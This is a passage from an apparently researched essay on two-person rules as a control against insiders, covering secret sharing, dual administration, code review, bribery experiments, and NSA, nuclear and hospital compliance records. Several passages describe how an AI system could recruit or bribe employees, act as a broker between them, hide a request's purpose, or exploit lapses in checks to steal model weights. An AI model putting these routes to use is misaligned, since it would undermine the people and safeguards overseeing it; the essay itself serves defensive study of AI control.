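The crudest way to split a key is to cut it in half, which weakens it. If two people each know six digits of a twelve-digit code, either of them has only a million possibilities to try instead of a trillion. Ross Anderson's textbook chapter *Nuclear Command and Control* describes a better method that banks use for cash machine keys, in which each person gets a number and the two add up to the key. Neither number is useful alone, but if either is lost, so is the key. Shamir's k-of-n scheme of 1979 solves this problem by letting any k of the n shares recover the key. George Blakley independently invented another scheme that year that also solves it.

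Suppose the secret is 42, and a company wants any two of its three directors to be able to recover it. All the arithmetic runs from 0 to 96 and then starts again at 0, like a clock with 97 hours. The company picks a random number in that range, say 30, and calls it the step. It adds the step to the secret once for the first director, twice for the second and three times for the third:

- The first director's share is 42 + 30 = 72.
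- The second director's share is 42 + 60 = 102, which is 5 on the clock.
- The third director's share is 42 + 90 = 132, which is 35 on the clock.

The company then destroys its own copies of the secret and the step. To recover the secret, the first two directors subtract 72 from 5 to get −67, which is 30 on the clock. That is the step, and subtracting it once from 72 gives the secret, 42. The second and third directors get the same step from 35 − 5, and subtracting it twice from 5 gives −55, which is again 42 on the clock.

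Acting alone, the first director knows only that the secret plus the step comes to 72 modulo 97. The secret could be 42 with a step of 30, 0 with a step of 72, or 90 with a step of 79. Each of the 97 possible secrets fits exactly one step, and the company chose the step at random, so the share makes no secret more likely than the others, and a faster computer would not help the director find the right one.

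In geometric terms, the shares are points on a line, and the secret is the place where the line crosses an axis. Two points determine a line, so two shares reveal the secret but one does not. Three points determine a plane, which allows more elaborate rules. Anderson imagines that Britain wants a weapon to remain usable after the prime minister's assassination. Each minister gets a point on a secret line, and each general gets a point on a plane that contains the line. Two ministers, three generals, or one minister and two generals can then recover the code.

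Requiring several holders to take part doesn't ensure that they understand what they are approving. Two shares recover the key whether their owners agreed to a sensible request, were threatened, or believed they were restoring a routine backup. In the 2025 theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, the required signers approved a transfer that was misdescribed on their screens. The key is also exposed when the holders combine their shares, because anyone who controls the computer they use can copy it. Threshold signatures, a later development, avoid this exposure by letting each holder contribute part of a digital signature without anyone assembling the key, but signers can still be deceived about what they are signing.

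### Two administrators for one change

System administrators are hard to bring under a two-person rule because their work normally requires full control of a machine. In *Two-Person Control Administration* (2009), Potter, Bellovin and Nieh presented a prototype called ISE-T, for "I See Everything Twice." It gives two administrators separate copies of the system, and each carries out the same task on their own copy. ISE-T then compares the files they changed. If the changes match, it applies them to the real system; otherwise, it shows both administrators the differences.

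This check stops a lone defector from adding a secret account or weakening a firewall, because the colleague's independent copy will not contain the same change.

Potter and colleagues tested the comparison with nine experienced computer users and eleven tasks. On eight tasks, such as upgrading the system or changing its name, the users' results matched even when they had used different tools. The results differed on two legitimate tasks, one of which was installing a remote login service that generates a different random encryption key each time. They also differed on the last task, which was to hide a backdoor anywhere in the system, as the designers had hoped.

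The test gives good evidence that the comparison can handle ordinary work, but weaker evidence that it stops a determined insider, because none of the eleven tasks had an administrator try to get a harmful change past an honest colleague. For example, if administrators get used to accepting that random keys differ, a defector can supply a weak one made by hand. The designers suggest creating random keys on the real machine after both administrators have finished.

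The two administrators also settle any differences between their changes by talking, so the check is no longer independent. A persuasive defector can then convince the colleague to add the extra line too. If both work from the same false instructions, their changes will match from the start, and ISE-T will apply them.

Potter and colleagues concede that doing everything twice would cost too much for many companies, and they describe two cheaper modes. In the approver mode, one administrator does the work and a more senior one reviews it before it takes effect. In the audit mode, changes take effect immediately and somebody examines the log later. Auditing may deter a defector who fears getting caught, but one who doesn't has enough time to install a backdoor and use it.

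### Code review, signed builds and temporary access

The approver mode resembles mandatory code review, which is now common in software companies, including AI developers. A programmer proposes a change, and the system that stores the code will not accept it until another authorized person approves. To work against a defector, the system has to ignore the programmer's own approval and cancel a colleague's approval if the programmer edits the code afterwards. Otherwise the programmer can get a harmless version approved and then replace it. Even then, the reviewer sees only what the programmer has written and, unlike the second administrator in ISE-T, never does the task independently. Some companies now use AI systems for part of the reviewing, so the second approval may not come from a person.

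Computers run a program built from the code that reviewers read, so an engineer who builds that program on a laptop can add code that no one reviewed. Signed builds are meant to prevent this. A separate service builds the program from the reviewed code and attaches a digital signature recording which code it used, and the company's machines run only programs with that signature. SLSA, an industry framework for grading protection against software tampering, requires review by two trusted people at its highest level for source code and signed build records at its upper levels for builds.

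Somebody still has to trust the build service, but a second party can check it by building the same code and comparing the results. In the ISE-T test, all the users who compiled a program from the same source code produced the same file. Some programs, including the Linux kernel, need some adjustment before this works because they record details such as the time of the build.

Companies also limit how long anyone holds dangerous permissions. Under time-limited access, which the large cloud providers offer, an engineer normally has no access to a sensitive system. To get it, the engineer gives a reason and a colleague approves the request. The access expires after, say, an hour. This leaves fewer powerful accounts for a thief to steal. But the colleague approves only the access, not what the engineer does with it, so an engineer who gives an honest-sounding reason can act alone for an hour.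 For the most dangerous acts, such as copying a secret key, requiring approval for the act itself is safer.

### Who can change the rule

All of these tools depend on settings that somebody controls. Saltzer and Schroeder explained the difficulty by asking whether a user named O'Hara could get into a certain file. Checking the list of people with access isn't enough, because O'Hara may be able to edit the list, or to edit the list of people who can edit it, and so on.

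With code review, for example, an administrator may be able to switch off the review requirement, add harmful code, and switch the requirement back on a minute later. A log may record this, but the same administrator may also control the log. Potter and colleagues raised this objection to older systems that divided administrators' roles, because a rogue administrator could replace the part of the software that kept the roles apart. ISE-T still leaves this power with whoever installs it and maintains the machine it runs on. Li and colleagues assume in their mathematics that no permission grants another, so their results don't cover the right to assign roles, which grants all the others.

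The risk from people who can change the rule alone can easily exceed the risk from collusion. In the earlier example of 100 insiders, each with a 1% chance of being a defector, fixed random pairs reduced the risk to 0.5%. Suppose that five of the 100 can each change the rule alone. The chance that at least one of them is a defector is 1 − 0.99^5, or 4.9%, about ten times the risk from the pairs. If changing the rule takes any two of the five, this risk falls to 0.1%, even if defectors can choose each other.

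A rule also fails when one person has two identities. Computers count principals, Saltzer and Schroeder's term for the entities to which a system grants permissions. A principal is usually an account, and the software cannot verify who is using it. A defector might know a colleague's password, find the colleague's computer unlocked, or still have access to an old test account. Whoever controls an automated account that can approve changes can use it as the second approver. Delegation can also give one person both roles, without any theft. Anderson warns that a commander's death should not leave the deputy with both halves of a key, and that banks must watch for the same problem when one officer covers for another.

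The most direct remedy is to require two people to change the rule's own settings, create an account or reset a colleague's password. Sybase's manual suggests giving the roles of system administrator and security officer to different people, so that the person who runs the machine does not also control its permissions. Physical security keys make accounts harder to borrow, as long as nobody can issue a replacement alone. Logs are more useful if they are kept on a machine that the administrators cannot alter. Emergency accounts that bypass the usual approvals should also require two people, for example by splitting the password between them. Somebody still has physical access to the hardware, and the only way to apply a two-person rule there may be a locked room that nobody enters alone.

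## Laboratory experiments on joint decisions

Software can require a second person's approval, but it can't make that person refuse a bad request. Economists have tested how often people refuse by having volunteers play bribery games, usually for small sums of real money. If the two officials in a game decide independently, requiring both to agree should reduce the rate of corruption from p to p², as with the independent partners discussed earlier. Some experiments found a reduction, but corruption almost doubled in the most detailed one.

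### One official or two

For *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, Schikora (2011) ran his game at the University of Munich with 192 participants, who earned points worth 5 euro cents each. In the basic version, one participant plays a briber and another an official. Both start each round with 12 points, and each round has three stages.

1. The briber offers the official between 0 and 12 points. The experimenter triples the offer, on the assumption that money means more to a poor official than to a wealthy client.
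2. The official accepts or rejects the bribe. An official who rejects it keeps only the original, untripled amount, and the rest goes to the public.
3. An official who accepts then decides whether to do the briber a favor. The favor costs the official 4 points, earns the briber 16, and costs the public 24. If the official takes the bribe and does nothing, the public loses only 4.

The "public" was four other participants, whose pay went up or down. In some sessions, a donation to Doctors Without Borders took their place. The instructions used neutral words such as "transfer" and "bonus" and never mentioned bribes.

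If the briber offers 5 points and the official does the favor, both end the round with 23 points. But if the official pockets the bribe and does nothing, the official ends with 27 and the briber with 7. In the last round, a purely selfish official would never do the favor, and a briber who expected this would pay nothing. The same reasoning applies to the round before, and so on back to the first. Bribery can start only if the two trust each other. Schikora gave them a reason to trust each other by keeping the same people together for ten rounds.

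He compared four versions of the game. A corrupt deal here means that the official accepted the bribe and did the favor.

| Who decides | What each official gets from a bribe | Corrupt deals | Average bribe |
|---|---|---|---|
| One official, with the same briber every round | All of the tripled bribe | 25% | 3.18 points |
| One official, with each of two bribers in half of the rounds | All of the tripled bribe | 25% | 3.16 points |
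| Two officials together, with one briber | All of the tripled bribe, paid to each | 47% | 3.58 points |
| Two officials together, with two bribers | Half of the tripled bribe | 42% | 4.15 points |

Paying both officials in full gave each the same incentive as a lone official, so any difference in their behavior had to come from deciding together. Splitting the bribe is more realistic, because real bribers have limited budgets.

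The two officials first answered separately. If they disagreed, each saw the other's choice and answered again. If they still disagreed, they could exchange anonymous messages for one minute before a final answer. If their final answers differed, the corrupt option was rejected, so either official could block a deal by continuing to refuse it.

Lone officials completed 25% of deals, so if the two members of a pair decided independently, pairs would complete about 6%. They completed roughly seven times as many. The differences Schikora tested between pairs and lone officials were statistically significant (p-values from 0.002 to 0.042), but the samples were small, with 24 lone officials in the first version, 16 pairs in the third and 12 in the fourth. When the bribe was split, the completion rate fell only from 47% to 42%, a drop that could be chance (p = 0.082).

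Pairs were also better at bargaining. Schikora estimates that a lone official has a 15% chance of completing a deal for a bribe of 2 points, and a fully paid pair only 9%. For a bribe of 10 points, the chances are 72% and 92%. The pairs turned down small bribes and rewarded large ones, which gave bribers a reason to pay more.

### How objectors gave way

When each official received the full bribe, the two disagreed at first in 32% of transactions. Of those transactions, 73% still ended in a corrupt deal, although the objector only had to repeat the same answer to stop it. When the officials split the bribe, they disagreed at first in 39% of transactions, and 53% of those ended in a corrupt deal.

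Schikora attributes this to the officials' messages to each other, which he sorted into 132 statements. More than half were about how to earn more over the remaining rounds, usually by keeping the briber happy. One read, in translation, "Let us cooperate, otherwise we won't get any profit in the next period(s)." Only about 16 mentioned the harm to others. An argument about profit usually followed a moral one in the same conversation, and 82% of those exchanges ended in a corrupt deal. Schikora concludes that groups adopt whichever arguments best serve their members' earnings, and that the official who makes those arguments prevails.

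Some of the objectors may not have had moral reasons. Refusing to do the favor was also a way to cheat the briber, and a person who only wants to keep 4 more points is easy to persuade by pointing to future bribes. Someone who objects to the harm itself may resist longer. Sixteen statements are too few to tell, so the experiment is weaker evidence about honest second signers than its main figures suggest.

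The first answers are more useful for designing a rule. In the version with full pay, both officials chose the corrupt option immediately in 24% of transactions, almost the same as the 25% for lone officials. If the first refusal had been final, adding a second official would have changed almost nothing. Nearly all of the increase came from people who objected and then gave in. (They might have answered differently had they known that the first answer would count.)

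Still, even on first answers, adding a second official with a veto did not produce the expected drop in corruption. One reason is that officials in pairs were individually more willing to be corrupt. About 40% of their first answers favored the corrupt option, while lone officials chose it in 25% of deals. The other reason is that partners' answers tended to match, with a correlation of about 0.3. Both officials saw the same bribe and remembered the same earlier rounds, so a generous offer tempted both at once.

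Lambsdorff (2015), in *Preventing Corruption by Promoting Trust*, suggests why people might be more willing to act corruptly in pairs. Each person can tell themselves that taking something is acceptable as long as the other does not intervene. People who work together also develop sympathy for each other, and one who overlooks a colleague's first offense becomes entangled in the next. A control that signals distrust can also weaken the wish to be honest for its own sake. The 40% fits the first explanation but doesn't prove it, because the pairs had also talked in earlier rounds and received somewhat larger bribes.

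Lambsdorff concludes that the four-eyes principle does not help against corruption. He still accepts it for nuclear weapons, vaults and large bank transfers, where requiring a second person makes it harder for one person to make an error. This distinction is hard to maintain, because a briber can also approach the two people who know a vault's combination.

A larger experiment had a similar result to Schikora's. Frank, Li and colleagues (2015), in *Group Decision Making in a Corruption Experiment*, compared individuals with groups in China and Germany and found that groups were more corrupt in both countries, whether paying or taking bribes. The data file, Li, Bühren and Frank's *Converted data* (2015), covers 504 students at the University of Kassel and Nankai University, 64% of them women. German women, however, were less corrupt in groups than alone. All-female groups were the most honest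 in Germany, while in China mixed groups were more corrupt than single-sex groups. Because these patterns differed so much between the two countries, an employer would have no good reason to choose pairs by sex.

### Experiments in which the rule helped

Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019), in *Do two bribe less than one?*, added the second person to the bribing side, so that two bribers had to agree before they could pay an official. This made no difference when the game was played once, but it reduced bribes when the game was repeated. Repetition therefore does not always favor corrupt groups, although Schikora's ten-round experiment might suggest that it does.

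Horten (2018), in *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle*, noticed that the groups in Schikora's game and in that of Frank and colleagues could talk, whereas the two bribers could not. She tested whether talking mattered in an experiment with 177 participants, which she wrote up as a student seminar paper at the University of Passau.

In each of five rounds, the software drew two officials, and a firm could offer them a bribe. If both accepted, each official's payoff rose from 2 to 4 and the firm's rose from 6 to 12. There was a 0.3% chance of detection, which would have cost all three their earnings. In half of the conditions, the officials could chat for 30 seconds before deciding.

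Half a minute of chat barely changed how often individuals accepted a bribe (50% without chat, 52% with it), but it made partners' answers match more often. Without chat, both partners accepted 25% of the bribes, exactly the rate expected if they decided independently. With chat, both accepted 41% (p = 0.025). The share both refused also rose, from 25% to 38%. The correlation between partners' answers rose from zero to nearly 0.6. The messages were mostly short attempts to agree on an answer, and few people mentioned honesty or harm.

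Horten did not run a version of her game with one official. If a lone official would also have accepted about half of the bribes, the rule cut corruption in half when the officials could not talk, and from 50% to 41% when they could. This suggests that talking reduces the benefit of a second signer but does not necessarily reverse it.

The experiment has clear weaknesses. Participants played for snacks instead of money, and the harm to society consisted of Horten tearing up a blank sheet of paper. Firms also offered bribes less often when the officials could talk, 54% of the time compared with 67%. The officials completed 22% of all the bribes that firms could have offered with chat and 17% without. Horten describes this difference as significant too, but a standard test on her totals gives a p-value of about 0.24, so the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence for the finding about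 matching answers.

*How Do Intermediaries Affect the Effectiveness of the Four-Eyes-Principle?* (Fan, Ying and colleagues, 2019) reports another experiment, in which the rule significantly reduced corruption by making the outcome more uncertain. This benefit disappeared when the researchers added an intermediary who knew the lowest bribe an official would accept. The result fits an earlier finding that intermediaries significantly increased corruption between citizens and officials, described in Agencia SINC's *Intermediaries Increase Corruption* (2014).

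These results matter for AI because an AI system that talks to many employees could be an unusually good intermediary. It could learn what each of them wants and tell each that a colleague has already agreed, so no employee would have to risk asking another.

### Lying together without talking

Dice experiments show that preventing two signers from talking does not rule out collusion. *Cost-free charity facilitates dishonesty in a dice-rolling experiment* describes a design by Ori Weisel and Shaul Shalvi in which two players who cannot see each other each roll a die in private. The first reports a number, and the second sees it before reporting. They earn money only if the numbers match, and higher numbers pay more. Two fives, for example, pay each player 5 euros. They play 20 rounds, and the computer picks one round for payment.

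Honest players would match about once in six rounds. The second player can create a match in every round by lying, and the first can raise the payment by always claiming a six. Weisel and Shalvi found that the reports were very far from what fair dice produce, and much further than when people played only for themselves. Wouda and colleagues later repeated the main version and found the same pattern but a smaller effect, which they attributed partly to differences in the participants. In *Collaborative Settings Increase Dishonesty*, Du, Ma and colleagues (2021) seated the pairs face to face and again found more dishonesty than among individuals.

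The first player's report works as a proposal. From a string of sixes, the second player can infer that the first is probably lying and would welcome a match, yet the first player has said nothing that a colleague could report. A defector at work might similarly break a small rule in front of a partner and wait to see what happens. If the partner says nothing, the defector has learned something useful at very little risk.

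### From volunteers to insiders

Helping an AI do grave harm differs from these games in several ways, and the differences do not all favor the rule.

The most important difference from a workplace is probably reporting. In Schikora's and Horten's games, an honest official could block a deal but could not turn anyone in. In the recruiting model discussed earlier, this means that r, the chance that someone reports an approach, is zero. A real employee who asks a colleague to help copy model weights risks dismissal and prison if the colleague tells somebody. In the earlier bribery game on which Horten modeled hers, even a 0.3% chance of losing all earnings significantly reduced corruption. Fear of exposure should therefore make the rule work considerably better in a workplace than in a laboratory.

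Participants in the games also did not have to search for an accomplice, because the briber made an offer to both officials at once and each knew that the other had received it. Outside the laboratory, a lone defector has to guess which colleague to ask. This difference also favors the two-person rule, unless an AI does the searching.

Much of the corruption in Schikora's game depended on future bribes. An official who did the favor could expect another bribe in the next round, and the most successful argument in the chats was that refusing would end the payments. Stealing model weights may take only one act. The helper would then have no later bribes to expect and no court to enforce the AI's promise of payment, so a bribe would be less tempting unless it were paid in advance.

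The harm in the games was tiny. A corrupt favor cost Schikora's public 24 points, or 1.20 euros. More people would presumably refuse to help cause a catastrophe, which again favors the two-person rule. But they would need to know what the request would lead to, and an AI has strong reason to hide that. The experiments also give some reason to doubt that greater harm deters people. In the game that Horten adapted, harm to outsiders had no apparent effect on bribery. Chen, Jiang and Villeval (2015), in *The Tragedy of Corruption*, added a risk of collective failure once too many officials took bribes, and honest officials still disappeared over time.

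Larger payments have the opposite effect. Participants in Schikora's experiment earned about 14 euros on average, while an AI with access to money might offer an employee more than a lifetime's salary. Pairs in that experiment responded more strongly to large bribes than lone officials did. Having to pay two people would not protect much against a briber who can afford to pay both in full. For people who help an AI because they believe in its cause, involving a colleague does not reduce the reward as splitting a bribe does.

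The effect of using volunteers, many of them students, is harder to judge. Employees with access to dangerous systems have usually passed some screening, and their employer can train them to refuse and report. But a real defector can ask a friend to cooperate, while Schikora's participants were strangers who interacted only by computer.

These differences make it likely that rates such as 42% or 47% greatly exaggerate how often two insiders would agree to do serious harm, so the rates are not a reason to abandon the two-person rule. The tendency of two people's answers to converge when they talk is more likely to carry over to the workplace, because it appeared even when the prize was a snack. An employer can guard against it by collecting the second signer's answer before the two discuss the request, and by treating a refusal as final for that pair. If the refusal was a mistake, someone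 outside the pair can review it, so that the defector has no chance to change the second signer's mind in private.

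## Inspections and observation of how the rules are followed

In the experiments, the second signer always took part, because the software would not continue otherwise. At work, people can skip the second person, and usually nothing bad happens when they do. Auditors, military investigators and hospital researchers have recorded how often people follow such rules when no attack is under way.

### The National Security Agency after Snowden

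The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the United States, had a strong reason to make a two-person rule work. Between August 2012 and May 2013, its contractor Edward Snowden copied about 1.5 million classified and sensitive documents in Hawaii, by the government's count. In June 2013 the agency's director, General Keith Alexander, told a House committee that he wanted closer oversight of the roughly 1,000 (Simeone, *NSA Chief*) system administrators with access to top secret information. One idea was to require two people to be present before anyone could access highly sensitive data, even for routine maintenance. According to Dark Reading's *NSA Tests IT Access Control Restrictions*, the two would have comparable authority and experience, which would make it easier for the second to object. A month later, Alexander said the agency had developed a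 "two-man rule" for its administrators (Democracy Now!, *NSA Chief*, 2013).

Two-person access to data centers and machine rooms became one of 40 measures in an NSA program called Secure the Net. The director wanted all 40 finished by June 2015, and that month the agency told Congress it had completed 34. Congress also ordered an outside audit, reported in the Department of Defense Inspector General's *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016). The auditors picked seven measures they considered especially important against insiders. They visited the agency's headquarters, its Texas center, the Utah Data Center and a research laboratory at North Carolina State University.

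Auditors from the Department of Defense Inspector General checked the two-person rule by reading policies and local procedures, interviewing the managers of the server rooms, reviewing logs, and trying to get into the server racks, the cabinets that hold the computers. They found that the sites followed a consistent process for authorizing people to enter the rooms, but at every site except headquarters they saw unlocked racks and unsecured sensitive equipment. The agency had no guidance on managing the keys and did not sufficiently oversee people and equipment in the rooms. The auditors judged that the agency had only partly implemented the two-person rule.

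An unlocked rack weakens the two-person rule because two people who enter together can easily end up in different aisles. One can then open a cabinet and attach a drive while the other is busy elsewhere, and the entry log will still show two names. The audit does not establish how often this could have happened. The version released in 2017 after a public records request, which Government Executive (2017) reported on, has many details blacked out.

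The agency had fully carried out only two of the seven measures, sorting administrators into tiers of access and counting them. It had partly carried out the two-person rule and a stronger login for administrators. It failed at the other three, which were to monitor what privileged users did, reduce their number, and reduce the number of people allowed to move data on removable media. The agency could not say how many people had been in either of these two groups before the breach, because it no longer had the spreadsheet listing one group and its list of the other had become corrupted. It made people reapply, treated the new totals as reductions, and then let both groups grow. For the reasons given earlier, that growth may matter more than the racks.

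Officials sometimes declared a measure complete before writing the internal report on it. The agency said that it had acted urgently after the breach, called its progress "a good news story", and pointed out that no single measure can stop every insider. This is a fair defense of the program as a whole, because the auditors examined only seven of its 40 measures, but it does not explain why a cabinet was unlocked three years later.

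The agency accepted the auditors' recommendations, but its own inspectors kept finding the same problem. Nextgov's *NSA Hasn't Implemented Post-Snowden Security Fixes, Audit Finds* (2018) reported that the agency still had not properly implemented two-person access for data centers and equipment rooms. Defense One (2019) reported the same finding a year later. The NSA Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2022) for the six months to March 2022 listed it as still outstanding, and the *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2022) for the next six months repeated it word for word, more than nine years after Alexander announced the rule. In that second period, inspectors also found unsecured equipment racks at one office and a lack of data center security at another. They inspected both offices remotely, which makes problems such as an open cabinet hard to notice.

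The finding never included a figure, so it could apply to most of the rooms or to a few with repeated violations. The agency may therefore have improved considerably between 2018 and 2022 without getting the finding removed. No public information shows whether the agency has since fixed the problem. The *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2023) lists older recommendations by number without describing them.

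### Nuclear weapons and missile crews

The American nuclear force screens its staff more closely than most employers and inspects them often. Its best-known lapses involved several different rules, and most did not violate the two-person rule.

On August 29, 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded twelve cruise missiles onto a B-52 bomber bound for Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana. All twelve should have carried dummy warheads, but six carried nuclear ones. The bomber sat at Minot overnight, flew to Barksdale the next day, and sat there for hours before a ground crew noticed the nuclear warheads. For about 36 hours, nobody knew that they had left storage.

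The crew that took the missiles out of storage, the crew that moved them, the crew that loaded them, and the bomber's navigator should all have caught the mistake. The Air Force's investigation found that airmen had skipped or cut short the required checks. The navigator inspected only the missiles under one wing, and those had dummy warheads. In 2008, a Defense Science Board task force under retired General Larry Welch traced the causes to more than a decade of declining attention to nuclear work.

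The airmen broke the rules on verifying what a missile carries and on keeping custody of nuclear weapons. They handled the missiles in teams, so they probably met the first part of the two-person rule, having a second person present, much of the time. But the rule also requires that person to be able to detect an incorrect action, and someone who believes a warhead is a dummy cannot do that. For the same reason, nobody treated the parked bomber as a no-lone zone. Each crew apparently assumed the previous one had checked, so four checks gave little more protection than one.

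The lapses by missile crews were less serious than they sound. In July 2008, three officers at Minot fell asleep while responsible for a component containing launch codes. They broke the rule on guarding classified material, but the codes were out of date and could not have launched anything. In October 2013, the Associated Press reported two incidents from earlier that year, one at Minot and one at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, in which one officer slept while the launch center's blast door was open. Crews work 24-hour shifts, and one of the two officers may sleep only if the door is closed, so these crews broke a rule meant to keep intruders out. A sleeping officer cannot serve as the second person needed to approve an action, but the other safeguards on a launch were still in place.

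The episode that involved the most people concerned cheating on an exam, not custody of weapons. In January 2014, the Air Force announced that investigators looking into illegal drugs had found messages in which Malmstrom's launch officers shared answers to a monthly proficiency exam. By the end of the month it had suspended 92 of the base's roughly 190 launch officers, either for cheating or for knowing about it and keeping quiet. The inquiry eventually identified 100 possible participants and cleared nine of them. The Air Force removed nine commanders, and the head of the missile wing resigned. The passing score was 90%, but officers said their superiors expected 100% and that anything less could hurt their careers.

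The officers broke exam rules, and no weapon left its place. The case still matters for two-person rules because all of these officers had passed the reliability program that is supposed to make them suitable partners. A pressure they all felt led about half of them to cheat or tolerate cheating, and such shared pressure makes two partners more likely to fail together. Their silence is just as worrying, because the recruiting model discussed earlier depends on people reporting an approach, and the Air Force learned of the cheating only by accident. But officers who stay quiet about cheating on an exam they consider unfair may still report a colleague who suggests stealing a warhead, so the rate of silence at Malmstrom is a poor estimate of the rate for a serious crime.

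### Double-checks of medicines

None of these investigations counted how often people followed the rule when nothing had gone wrong. The best count comes from a children's hospital in Australia, where a second nurse must check the dose of many medicines. In *Associations Between Double-Checking and Medication Administration Errors*, Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2021) had observers watch 298 nurses on nine wards give 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients. A reviewer who did not know how the nurses had checked each dose later compared the dose with the patient's records to find errors.

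If the first nurse shared information that could influence the second, the observers called the check "primed" instead of independent. Hospital policy required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses:

| What the nurses did | Doses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Independent double-check | 36 | 1% |
| Primed double-check | 3,296 | 92% |
| Incomplete check or none | 231 | 7% |

An audit of signatures would show that this hospital followed its rule about 93% of the time, but a second nurse calculated the dose herself only 1% of the time.

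For these doses, Westbrook and colleagues found no significant link between double-checking and errors. The odds of an error were 11% lower with a double-check, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 21% higher. A moderate benefit is therefore still possible, but a large one is unlikely. The study included only 36 independent checks, too few to show whether they work.

A primed check can add little even when both nurses do it conscientiously. Suppose a child weighs 12 kilograms, but a nurse misreads the chart as 20. She asks a colleague, "Twenty kilos at 15 milligrams a kilo, so 300, right?" The colleague confirms that 20 times 15 is 300. Both have followed the procedure, but the child gets a dose two-thirds too large. The colleague would have found the mistake only by going back to the chart.

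Voluntary checks looked more effective. Policy did not require a double-check for the other 1,577 doses, but nurses chose to do one for 416 of them, and the odds of an error were 29% lower for those doses. Nurses may have asked for help when they had a real doubt, and the colleague may then have checked properly. More careful nurses may also have asked more often, in which case the checks themselves lowered the odds by less than 29%.

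Second checkers can catch more under other conditions. In a 2018 simulation, Douglass and colleagues gave 43 pairs of nurses a case with two planted mistakes, a wrong vial and a dose that was wrong for the patient's weight. They told some pairs to use a single check and others a double-check. All the pairs that double-checked noticed the wrong vial, compared with 54% of those that did not. For the wrong dose, the figures were 33% and 9%, a difference that could be due to chance. The second person therefore helped most with the mistake that anyone could see on the label, and much less with the one that required redoing the calculation. An approver reading a defector's plausible request is in a situation closer to the second.

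### Why people stop checking

Time is the most obvious reason. The double-checks that Westbrook and colleagues observed took an average of 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours of work for every 1,000 doses. Interrupting a colleague for each check delays both nurses' patients. Staff see these delays every day, but they don't see the errors that the checks prevent. Priming saves some of that time without leaving a gap in the records. The NSA similarly complained to its auditors that it had to balance security against demands that changed daily.

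Trust has much the same effect. Watching a colleague closely can feel like an accusation, and it gets harder to justify after the colleague has done nothing wrong for years. Insisting on separate passwords can also seem petty. The NSA Office of the Inspector General found that a senior executive had given an assistant the passwords to a classified account so that the assistant could do administrative work under the executive's name. Neither appears to have meant any harm, but if a task had required approval from both of their accounts, the assistant could have given both approvals alone.

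People also pay less attention to checks that almost never find anything. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, volunteers searched cluttered images for tools, much as airport screeners search luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. They missed more because they had learned to answer "no" quickly, which was nearly always right, not because they were lazy or dishonest. A second signer who has approved a thousand legitimate requests is in the same position, and so is a programmer who reviews AI-written code all day. Requests from defectors are much rarer than one in a hundred, so the problem should be worse for these reviewers.

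A shortcut that causes no harm can become the normal way to work. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance" in her 1996 book on the Challenger space shuttle. Shuttle managers had accepted growing damage to the seals because earlier flights returned safely. New employees learn the shortcut from experienced colleagues and may never see the original procedure. At Minot, an airman could have skipped the check on almost any other day of his career without harm, because the warhead would have been a dummy.

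### The limits of an audit

Audits tend to overstate how well people follow a rule, because people behave better when someone is watching. Srigley and colleagues measured this in a Canadian hospital in 2014 by putting electronic counters on soap and sanitizer dispensers. Staff used the dispensers more than twice as often when they could see a hand hygiene auditor. The nurses in the Australian study also knew someone was watching, and the observers worked only between 7 a.m. and 10 p.m., so the 93% is best read as an upper bound. If an inspection is announced, a manager can also lock the cabinets the day before.

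Even an accurate rate of skipped checks understates the risk from a defector. If nurses skip 7% of checks at random, an accidental error has a 7% chance of going unchecked. But a defector can wait for a skipped check, and the chance of at least one in 50 occasions is 1 − 0.93^50, or about 97%. Real lapses are even easier to exploit because they cluster around particular shifts, rooms and colleagues, and an insider knows which ones. An AI system that can read schedules and access logs might find the pattern faster than any employee.

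Attacks can also be harder to notice than errors, because a defector prepares a false label or a good explanation, while a tired nurse does not try to make a wrong dose look right. Detection rates for honest mistakes may therefore overstate how often a partner would catch an attack. However, some deliberate acts are so strange that even an inattentive partner would react. Audits usually record only whether the second person was present and signed, so they cannot distinguish these cases.

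### What reduces routine violation

Physical enforcement, the kind of engineered safeguard that Pedersen describes, is the most reliable remedy where it is possible. In a launch center, the distance between the two keyholes enforces the rule even when the officers are bored. A data center could fit each rack with two locks, give the keys to different people, and sound an alarm if one person stays in the room after the other leaves. A door that takes two badges to open is not enough, because it doesn't stop one person from acting alone once both are inside.

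Hospitals have tested barcode systems that automate part of the check. Nurses scan the barcodes on the medicine and the patient's wristband, and the computer warns them if the two do not match. Poon and colleagues (2010) found errors other than bad timing in 11.5% of doses in hospital units without such a system and 6.8% in units with one. The scanner identifies the medicine from its barcode, while the colleague in the primed check can rely on what the nurse says it is.

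People also find ways around machines that enforce rules. Koppel and colleagues (2008) documented 15 kinds of workaround in hospitals with barcode systems. Some nurses kept spare copies of patients' barcodes on carts or doorframes and scanned those instead of the wristbands. They usually had a practical reason, such as a damaged wristband, a dead battery or a sleeping patient. An employer who wants a control to work therefore has to read the records of overrides and fix the problems that lead people to bypass it, because punishing workarounds without fixing their causes mostly teaches people to hide them.

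Rotation addresses trust, because a new partner has not learned the team's shortcuts and has less reason to overlook them. Banks similarly require employees in sensitive jobs to take two consecutive weeks off, so that someone else does their work and may notice irregularities. But rotation also gives two defectors more chances to be paired, as the earlier arithmetic showed, so it works best when the employer draws the pairs at random and announces them late. Someone new to the job may also be less able to tell a normal action from a harmful one.

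Planted test cases address the boredom of never finding anything. Airport X-ray software inserts images of weapons into pictures of real luggage and tells the screener afterwards. This makes targets more common and lets the employer measure how often screeners miss them. An employer with a two-person rule could occasionally send second signers requests they should refuse, such as a transfer to an unapproved destination or a colleague asking to be left alone in a locked room for five minutes. Some tests should contain false information that a signer can discover only by checking an independent source, because double-checks are weakest at catching such errors.

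Such tests can reveal failures that an audit of procedures would miss. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover testers from the Department of Homeland Security had carried banned items through American airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts, although the checkpoints had staff and working machines. But testing also lets a defector claim that a request was only a drill if their partner objects. Signers should therefore report every suspicious request to someone outside the pair who knows which requests are tests, and should never take a colleague's word that a request was a test.

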